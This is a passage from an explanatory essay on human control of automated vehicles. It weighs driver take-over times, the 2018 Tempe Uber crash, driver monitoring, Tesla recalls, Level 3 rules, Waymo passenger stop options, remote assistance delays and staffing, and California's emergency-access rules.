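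That reply is persuasive when conditions stay the same. But the classifier that relied on snow also had an excellent record before it misclassified a husky in winter. A car that brakes for white stripes may do well in a city where people mostly use crossings and badly in one where they don't, and its record in the first city would not reveal the problem. Tracking therefore matters even to someone who cares only about safety, because it helps to show whether a good record will continue when the company starts operating in a new city or changes the software.

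### Five questions that divide the four views

The driver-control, passenger-consent, meaningful-human-control and superior-safety views disagree on five questions:

1. Can a supervising driver notice a mistake and correct it in time? If not, a rule that keeps a driver in charge gives her the blame without the control.
2. Can anyone act during a driverless ride? Passenger consent is worth much less if the rider cannot stop the car and remote staff cannot respond soon enough.
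3. Can a crash record replace consent? The superior-safety view needs the answer to be yes, at least when the record is good enough and covers the right conditions.
4. Who may approve the car on behalf of the people it puts at risk? The woman at the kerb has agreed to nothing, so someone else's approval has to be legitimate for her too.
5. Who answers when the car makes the wrong decision? On the meaningful-human-control view, there has to be such a person before the car sets off. On the superior-safety view, a company or an insurer could settle the matter afterwards.

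## Can a supervising driver step in soon enough?

On the driver-control view, the person in the driving seat corrects the software's mistakes, which she can do only if she notices them in time. Researchers have timed thousands of people taking back control of a car from its software, mostly in simulators. They can roughly estimate how much time a driver needs, but it is harder to predict whether she will be watching.

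### The steps between a hazard and the brakes

Suppose a driver-assistance system is keeping a car in its lane at 72 km/h and fails to detect a stopped lorry. The driver must first notice the problem, either from an alarm or because the car isn't slowing down. She looks at the road, works out what is there, and decides whether to brake or steer, which may mean checking a mirror. Then she moves her hands and feet to the controls and acts. Take-over time runs from the alarm or the appearance of the hazard to her first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

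These steps overlap, and drivers can be physically ready to take over before they are mentally ready. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time people need to get physically ready barely changes from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time before they consciously control the car varies much more. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over. If a car hands over control once it detects hands on the wheel, the driver may therefore not yet understand why they need to take over.

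### Take-over time in seconds and metres

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which 4,556 participants took over from automation at Level 2 or above. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels about 54 m in that time, before the driver starts to slow it.

The studies gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Because the standard deviation is calculated from averages, it understates how much individual drivers vary. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

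The table adds the 25 m a car needs to brake to a stop from 20 m/s on a dry road. Its last column gives the warning a driver needs, which is how many seconds away the hazard must be at the car's current speed when she can first notice it.

| Driver | Time to respond | Distance to a stop | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving manually and alert | 0.65 s | 38 m | 1.9 s |
| Taking over, urgent situations | 2.25 s | 70 m | 3.5 s |
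| Taking over, average of all conditions | 2.72 s | 79 m | 4.0 s |
| Taking over with a device in the hand | 3.61 s | 97 m | 4.9 s |

Urgency has one of the largest effects on take-over time. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average when a collision was close, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger. They use extra time to check mirrors or adjust their seat, so an average take-over time reflects what drivers choose to do as well as how fast they can take over.

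Holding a phone or tablet matters almost as much. In direct comparisons, people holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel another 27 m. Watching something on a fixed screen added only about 0.3 seconds. People took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone, although five or fewer studies support each comparison. Older drivers were not consistently slower.

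Practice also helps. Participants responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, so the averages understate how long an unpractised driver would take, such as an owner whose car makes its first serious mistake after eight months.

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis of the National Technical University of Athens have since reviewed 51 studies of Level 2 and 3 automation. They found that take-over times were about 65% shorter with an alert and about 15% shorter with a head-up display. They also found that drivers took over more slowly when the request was urgent and faster in heavy traffic. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite, with drivers taking over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had to deal with other vehicles. The two reviews combine different experiments and define their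 categories differently, so the effect of traffic in particular remains unsettled.

They also found that shorter take-over times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes, according to NRSO, the university's road-safety site. Urgent situations require drivers to act both quickly and forcefully, so hurrying may not cause the crashes, but drivers who take over quickly do not necessarily respond well.

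These figures are also a poor guide to how the people most likely to crash would respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that experiments leave anyone who never responded out of the average, and that only five of their 129 studies used a real car. Some drivers also take much longer than average to respond. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower would take 8 seconds to respond and travel 160 m in that time.

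Drivers in real cars can respond much faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers recorded. But these were test vehicles, and their drivers were presumably watching for faults because that was their job.

### Why attention drifts

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied a similar problem in the 1940s, after the British air force found that radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it affects even people who are trying hard to concentrate.

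Drivers may also come to trust the car too much. Each uneventful trip gives a driver some sound evidence that the car can cope, because on most trips it can. If a system makes one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 km, someone who drives 1,000 km a month will typically go most of a year without seeing one. If the maker then improves the system tenfold, she may go eight years, and by then checking her messages will seem reasonable. Over-trust therefore tends to grow as the software improves, while the consequences of a single lapse stay just as bad.

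### The Tempe crash, second by second

In March 2018 Uber was testing automated Volvo SUVs on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving on a mapped route. One employee supervised from the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and intervene in an emergency.

At 9:58 pm on 18 March, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and video of the operator.

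| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
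| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in its path, and began holding back the brakes for one second | Kept looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to hold back the brakes | Looked up |
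| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began steering left |

The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. Its designers also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

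Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could prevent the crash entirely within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

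If the car had braked fully, at the software's limit of 7 m/s², as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 28 km/h. But the engineers had also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit in place, removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, not much lower than it was.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

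The operator could not reasonably have prevented the crash in the final 1.2 seconds, because even the test drivers' average response would have taken nearly all of that time. She needed to see Herzberg earlier. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away. If she had responded within 2 seconds, the car would have travelled 40 m in that time, then about 22 m more under full braking, and stopped about 12 m short. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The street was dark, but investigators who went there at the same hour could see much better than the dashboard video suggests.

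The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB treats this as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and places much of the responsibility for managing it on Uber. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely reviewed the video of its operators.

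### How a car checks that its driver is watching

The older method of driver monitoring uses a sensor in the steering column to measure the small twisting force of hands on the wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car issues a warning. The method is cheap, but it doesn't measure whether the driver is paying attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or hang a weight on it, and a careful driver with a very light grip may get unnecessary warnings.

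A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring her attention. Software estimates where her head and eyes are pointing and whether her eyelids are closed, usually with infrared light so it works at night. Dark glasses or a covered lens can defeat some systems. Even a perfect camera could show only that she was looking at the road, and people sometimes look straight at a hazard without noticing it.

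Driver monitoring can also act too late to prevent a crash. Uber's operator looked down 6 seconds before impact, so the first warning under the original UN Regulation 171, due within 5 seconds, could have come with only one second left. The rule would have worked much better for her 26.5-second glance, because the car would have had to begin stopping itself within 18 seconds. Monitoring is good at interrupting long spells of inattention and may discourage the habit, but a short glance away at the wrong moment can still be fatal.

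In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems and judged one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In another of its studies, people who drove a Tesla for a month learned to respond to the attention reminders before they escalated, but did more unrelated things between reminders. This suggests that drivers partly learn how to pass the system's attention checks.

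### The investigations of Tesla's supervised systems

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation it closed in April 2024. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and concluded that this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes (The Washington Times, 2024).

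Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update meant to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked. At least 20 updated cars had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

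NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by January 2026. That is nearly 99%, an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether the drivers pay more attention.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also under investigation. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into how it performs when sun glare, dust or other conditions obscure its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its view had deteriorated or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software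 that detects poor visibility, but its own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

*NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the upgraded inquiry covers 3.2 million cars and is a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. A separate inquiry into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road had reached 62 complaints by December 2025, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Many of the drivers involved in accidents told regulators that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla replies that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

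A supervising driver's duty doesn't depend on an alarm. In strong glare, for example, the driver should slow down even if the car gives no alert. But the software can fail without detecting the failure, and drivers take longer to respond when there is no alert. The duty is therefore hardest to perform when a failure goes undetected, which is the situation for which the law requires a driver.

In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) described three further fatal crashes in partly redacted federal records. A record that the system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash, or that a person driving without it would have avoided the crash. The records document how supervision fails, but they can't show how often, because they don't include the distance that attentive and inattentive drivers covered.

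### Level 3, where the car has to ask

A Level 3 driver may look away, so the car must give her time to take back control. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets the international rules for a Level 3 system that keeps the car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited the system to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

When the system approaches its limits, it issues a take-over request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system may begin to stop the car, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It may start earlier if the system or the car has a severe fault. While stopping, it turns on the hazard lights and generally slows at no more than 4 m/s².

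At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 m during those 10 seconds and another 160 m while braking to a stop. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 m. The system must also brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, including while it waits for the driver. This is the important difference from Level 2, where the driver must react if the software doesn't.

Under the regulation, if the driver simply takes hold of the wheel after a request, the automated driving ends only if the car also confirms that she is attentive, for instance because she is looking mainly at the road. Before any request, she can watch a film on the car's screen but can't sleep, and the system has to check that she is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate movements within the past 30 seconds.

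Ten seconds is a reasonable allowance. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss judged it adequate, and another considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Ten seconds would cover even the older reader who needed 8, though she would have little time left to understand the traffic. Very long allowances have drawbacks too, because drivers may treat an early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed period suits everyone, and propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. This is sensible, but the prediction would have to be reliable for unusual drivers as well as typical ones.

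Stopping the car when the driver does not respond is also only a partial solution. A car stopped in a motorway lane is much safer than an uncontrolled one, but it is still a hazard that other drivers have to react to.

Few people can buy such a system. In spring 2026, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* still described Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as the only one available to American consumers, on certain roads in California and Nevada. Mercedes had already decided to omit it from its revised S-Class, and BMW was reportedly dropping its own system from the 7 Series. The main expansion is in China, which has newly approved saloons with such systems.

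### Feeling in control

An experiment published in May 2026 gives some reason to doubt that drivers can tell when they are losing control. If they could, they might compensate by paying more attention. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a virtual-reality driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car kept to 50 km/h on a winding two-way road and repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic. Participants could steer but had no pedals.

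The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. With shared control, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel continuously, so the driver could feel which way the software was steering and push against it. With traded control, the software steered until the driver applied a small force, then stopped steering completely, and began to take over again once the driver had let go for a second. Each participant drove four trials with each kind of control. In every trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit them if the driver did nothing. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they felt in control, responsible and safe, among other things.

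Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. This supports designs that keep the driver's hands involved. But people who reacted more slowly tended to report having *more* control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Of the 15 links they expected between behaviour and ratings, the data supported only one: the more drivers and software fought over the wheel, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. (It understood nothing, since it was following a recorded path.)

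George and colleagues suggest that drivers who reacted slowly felt more in control because late reactions require bigger corrections, and a big correction feels more like being in charge. Complacency might also explain the pattern, but they note that the pattern reverses when they compare the two modes, as shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control.

They call the results preliminary, and the experiment was small and unrepresentative. Participants were young, knew that the software might fail, and met a failure every couple of minutes, so the experiment did not test vigilance over months of ordinary driving. The results do count against using drivers' confidence as evidence that they have meaningful control. They suggest that a carmaker would learn little about whether its customers could avoid a motorcyclist by asking them how firmly in charge they felt.

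### What drivers do catch

Supporters of driver control can accept most of this and still defend supervision, because many hazards take several seconds to develop. Signs warn of roadworks in advance, traffic slows visibly, and a car in the wrong lane usually stays there for a while. At 72 km/h, an attentive driver with an average take-over time needs about 4 seconds of warning, and often gets it.

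They can also point out that the statistics omit successful interventions. A driver who brakes early because the car seems not to have detected a queue produces no crash report. The 1,143 take-overs in the manufacturers' records suggest that people intervene regularly, although nobody knows how many prevented a crash.

About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took the controls within 3 seconds. This is a good argument for better alerts and closer monitoring instead of removing the driver. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention as they drove, and allowed Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own system.

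Intervening can also cause harm. In an earlier incident, another Uber operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which was probably better than hitting the oncoming vehicle. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a fatal crash in Texas in which a Tesla driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down and ran into a family's home.

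The case for relying on a supervising driver is strongest for hazards she can see coming, provided she stays alert. It doesn't extend to the shortest emergencies. If a child steps out 10 m in front of a car travelling at 36 km/h, the car needs a little over 6 m to brake, which leaves the driver less than 0.4 seconds to react. Even a fully attentive driver will probably be too late, so protecting the child depends on the software braking by itself.

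## What passengers and remote staff can do in a driverless ride

In May 2026, a Waymo ride from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco frightened Elliot Slade and his fiancée. About five minutes along Highway 101, the car reached roadworks and tried to merge. It then drove through the cones into the closed lane and sped up, and a highway patrol car chased it while someone shouted "Stop Waymo", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo as it sped through construction*, Slade says the car sped for roughly 20 seconds and was going 70 mph. "No one was picking up," he says. The couple heard from a Waymo representative only after the car had left the motorway and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood, when she asked whether they wanted to continue the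 journey.

At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 m a second, so in 20 seconds it travels about 630 m. A controller that sends 20 commands a second, as the research system DIVA does, would issue 400 in that time, too quickly for a person to approve any of them. But 20 seconds is long enough for a passenger to decide that the car should stop. If Slade had asked for a stop after five seconds and the car had immediately braked at a moderate 4 m/s², it would have stopped about 280 m into the closed lane, less than halfway along.

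### What a rider can press

Waymo riders can end a trip early. Waymo's *In-car features* describes a "Pull over" option in the phone app and on the car's screen, where it is listed under the cabin preferences. When a rider selects it, the car looks for a safe place to stop unless the rider cancels the request. A frightened passenger might not think to look under cabin preferences. Neither news account reports whether Slade and his fiancée tried the option.

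Riders can also reach a person by tapping the Support button on the car's screen or calling through the app, according to Waymo's *Contact Support*. In an emergency, they can dial 911 from the app, which also alerts Waymo's support staff, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* says that if the car detects a collision, support staff contact the riders and call the emergency services.

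The doors are of little use while the car is moving. Slade pointed out that he and his fiancée couldn't open one, but an open door would not have helped them at 70 mph. Getting out may be a poor choice even after an unplanned stop. Waymo warns that its cars sometimes stop in the road if that is the safest option, and tells riders to stay inside with their seat belts fastened and contact Support.

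MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, has fitted its test vehicles with a physical red SOS/Stop button above the seat, next to an ordinary support button. According to MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*, pressing the red button immediately connects the rider to the control centre, and the safety driver on board will also help. A red button is much easier to find than a menu. MOIA also warns that it may exclude people from the tests if they misuse the button, which is understandable but could make a nervous rider hesitate when they need help.

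### What happens after a request to stop

According to Waymo's description, tapping "Pull over" tells the software to reach a safe place and stop there, rather than applying the brakes directly. As with a confirmed lane change, the software still decides how to do this, and it keeps avoiding other traffic on the way.

An orderly stop takes time. Suppose a car is doing 70 mph on a motorway, one lane away from an empty hard shoulder. The rider needs 5 seconds to realise that something is wrong and find the control. The car needs perhaps 10 more to wait for a gap and change lanes, then 16 to brake gently to a stop at 2 m/s². In total, the stop takes about 30 seconds and 700 m. Without a hard shoulder, the car might have to continue to the next exit. An orderly stop could therefore have taken longer than the 20 seconds Slade spent in the closed lane.

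Braking as hard as possible at the press of a button would stop the car sooner but can cause a crash. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² with another car one second behind, and both can brake equally hard, the driver behind avoids a collision only by reacting within that second. If she takes 1.5 seconds, she will hit the front car at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the front car had braked at 2 m/s² instead, she would be travelling only 3 m/s faster than it when she began braking, with a gap of about 29 m in which to slow down.

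The software chooses where to stop using the same model of the road that may already be wrong. If it has classified a closed lane as open, it may also choose an unsafe place to stop. A second, simpler control would therefore be useful, one that slows the car steadily in its lane with the hazard lights on. This would sometimes be the wrong response, but it would depend less on the software's interpretation of the scene, and in a closed lane with workers ahead it would have been much better than continuing at 70 mph.

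The European Union comes closest to requiring a control of this kind. Under its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, occupants must have a way to request a stop. The car should then normally slow at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers of driverless passenger cars to certify that staff and passengers can talk to each other if a failure or danger arises. Manufacturers must also describe how the car will come to a controlled stop after a failure, away from moving traffic where practicable. The certifications for driverless cars do not require a control that lets a passenger order that stop. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which supplies the definitions for both sets of rules, describes a passenger as someone with "no role in the operation"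 of the vehicle, although a passenger may summon it and enter a destination.

The Chinese transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 let cities allow driverless taxis in designated areas, provided there is at least one remote safety officer for every three cars.

The passenger-consent view needs more than California requires. A rider can withdraw consent only if the control is easy to find, the car confirms it received the request, and the car then stops within a time the company stated in advance, none of which is technically difficult.

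### How remote assistance works

Waymo revealed at a US Senate commerce committee hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified at the hearing alongside a Tesla executive (SlashGear, *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*).

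Markey, a member of the committee, also wrote to seven companies that month to ask what their remote staff do. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, which Markey published in one file with letters from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and others. These replies are the most detailed public account of this work, though the companies wrote them to reassure a critic.

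At Waymo, a request for remote assistance goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do so even when the software could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification for that type of question.
3. The car goes on driving, or waiting, under its own control. In the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before the agent answers.
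4. The agent replies. The task may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, or as involved as suggesting a path round an obstacle.
5. The software checks the advice against what its sensors currently detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.

Waymo's letter describes a car that waited for the road to clear before following an agent's suggested route, because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned movements. Staff at May Mobility, a shuttle operator, can approve a move the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. This is close to the driver-confirmed manoeuvre in UN Regulation 171, except that the person confirming it is not in the vehicle and the software can still block the move.

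Waymo's agents respond to requests from cars rather than watching them continuously. This is less tedious than supervising from the driving seat, and it avoids much of the inattention that contributed to the Tempe crash. But a mistake that the software does not detect will not prompt a request. If the software classified the closed lane on Highway 101 as open, agents may not have known about it until the passengers called.

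### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of this safeguard.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the arms still out. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says that there was no crash and that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

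The software formally made the final decision, but it can reject an agent's advice only when it has some reason to think the advice is wrong. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can wait because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when the software sends an agent a question because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has little to check the answer against. The agent's "No" therefore decided the matter in practice. Agents have more power over the decision the more a question is about what something means.

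The agent was in Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against Waymo's overseas staff. Markey's office objects to those staff over licensing and connection delays, and it wondered whether this agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold licences from there, although the company trains them on the road rules of the places its cars serve.

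This case better supports the superior-safety argument that people can spoil good decisions. The car had stopped correctly, and a person's answer set it moving again. We can't tell from one case how often that happens compared with how often an agent prevents a mistake, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

Agents are also useful once the danger has passed. After a Waymo hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

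### Remote driving at walking pace

A remote driver does in real time what a person in the driving seat would do, including braking, steering and accelerating. California's rules treat this as a separate job from remote assistance because only a remote driver has direct control of the vehicle.

Tesla allows remote driving in its Texas robotaxis as a last resort. Staff can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, for instance to move a stranded car out of the way. They can also talk with riders, unlock the doors, change the destination and move the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

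Waymo says it has never used remote driving. But if a car has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

The speed limits make sense because a remote driver acts on delayed images. Suppose images take 0.25 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.65 seconds to respond, and the command takes 0.25 seconds to return. In those 1.15 seconds, the car travels about 5 m at 10 mph and 36 m at 70 mph. Remote driving could have helped to recover Slade's car after it had stopped, but steering it through the cones remotely would have been dangerous.

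### Answers that go out of date

Companies report delay in different ways, so their figures need careful comparison. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Figures from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey put Nuro's delay at 200 milliseconds and Motional's at 300 from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. No federal standard limits the delay.

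These numbers cover only the transmission. Someone also has to read the question, look at the scene and choose an answer, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If it takes five seconds, using an agent in the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds, or 4%. The argument over distance is therefore about the smaller part of the delay.

How long an answer stays correct matters more. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, give the example of a car that asks a remote operator whether a gap in traffic is big enough for a left turn. The right answer may be "go" when the operator sees the picture and "wait" by the time the car acts on the answer.

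They tested this in the CARLA simulator on a merge, a right turn and a left turn, each with another vehicle approaching. A computer rule stood in for the human operator. It called off the manoeuvre when the probability of a collision appeared to exceed 30%, and the car then braked. One version of the rule did not account for the delay before the car acted, while the other used a map of how the danger would grow during that delay. The table shows the percentage of the 100 runs in each setting that ended in a collision.

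| Total delay | Merge, no map | Merge, with map | Right turn, no map | Right turn, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100% | 16% | 81% | 9% |
| 300 ms | 100% | 37% | 83% | 34% |
| 400 ms | 100% | 66% | 97% | 73% |

In the right turn, the danger rose abruptly when the car began to turn. The operator registered high risk 0.29 seconds late with a 100-millisecond delay and 0.75 seconds late with a 200-millisecond delay. At delays of 300 milliseconds or more, it detected some risk but did not register high risk at all before the collision. In the left turn, the same thing happened at delays beyond 200 milliseconds.

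Waymo's round-trip delay is about 300 to 500 milliseconds, not including the time a person needs to think. The high collision rates in the simulation don't predict how robotaxis would perform, because the simulated car relied on the operator to call off the manoeuvre, whereas commercial companies say their software avoids collisions by itself. But the rates are still a good reason never to ask a remote operator this kind of question. The map helped a great deal when the delay was 200 milliseconds and much less at 400, so better displays will not make up for an answer that takes several seconds.

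Remote staff can sensibly answer questions whose answers will still hold ten seconds later, such as whether a road is closed or a parked lorry is going to move. The question about the school bus was one of these, and the agent got it wrong for some other reason.

### When many cars ask at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. Waymo refused to give Markey its operating ratio, saying it was confidential.

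The published figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was then giving over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride could have had an average of at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars were clearly driving themselves most of the time. By late November Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles and would have needed about 105 agents on duty to keep the same ratio of agents to vehicles.

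A small pool of staff works well if cars run into trouble at different times. In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that some stalled in the middle of intersections.

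Waymo explained after the outage that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends staff a request to confirm. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting.

Suppose 1,000 cars send a request at once, 70 agents are free, and each answer takes 20 seconds. The agents can answer 3.5 requests a second, so the last car waits nearly five minutes. With one person for every three cars, as in the Chinese guidelines, the longest wait would be about a minute, but employing that many people would remove much of the financial advantage of a driverless taxi.

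Each waiting car was probably safe when considered alone, since a stationary car rarely hits anyone. The harm came from many cars waiting at once in places where others needed to pass, so a safety check of one car at a time would miss it.

A cheaper remedy is to have cars request help from remote staff less often. A car that can cross a junction without confirmation when the traffic lights are out doesn't have to wait in a queue for a reply, but it loses whatever protection the human check gave. Companies can also take cars off the road before the queue builds up. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more people or move work to another centre.

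### Emergency callers in California

Emergency crews urgently need to reach someone who can move a driverless car. In Austin, officials reported that a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. In April, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new duties for companies and a way for police to cite them for traffic violations.

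Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars on its roads to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must also be able to reach staff within 30 seconds through a voice device. Whoever answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These rules give the emergency services authority over an individual car during a drive.

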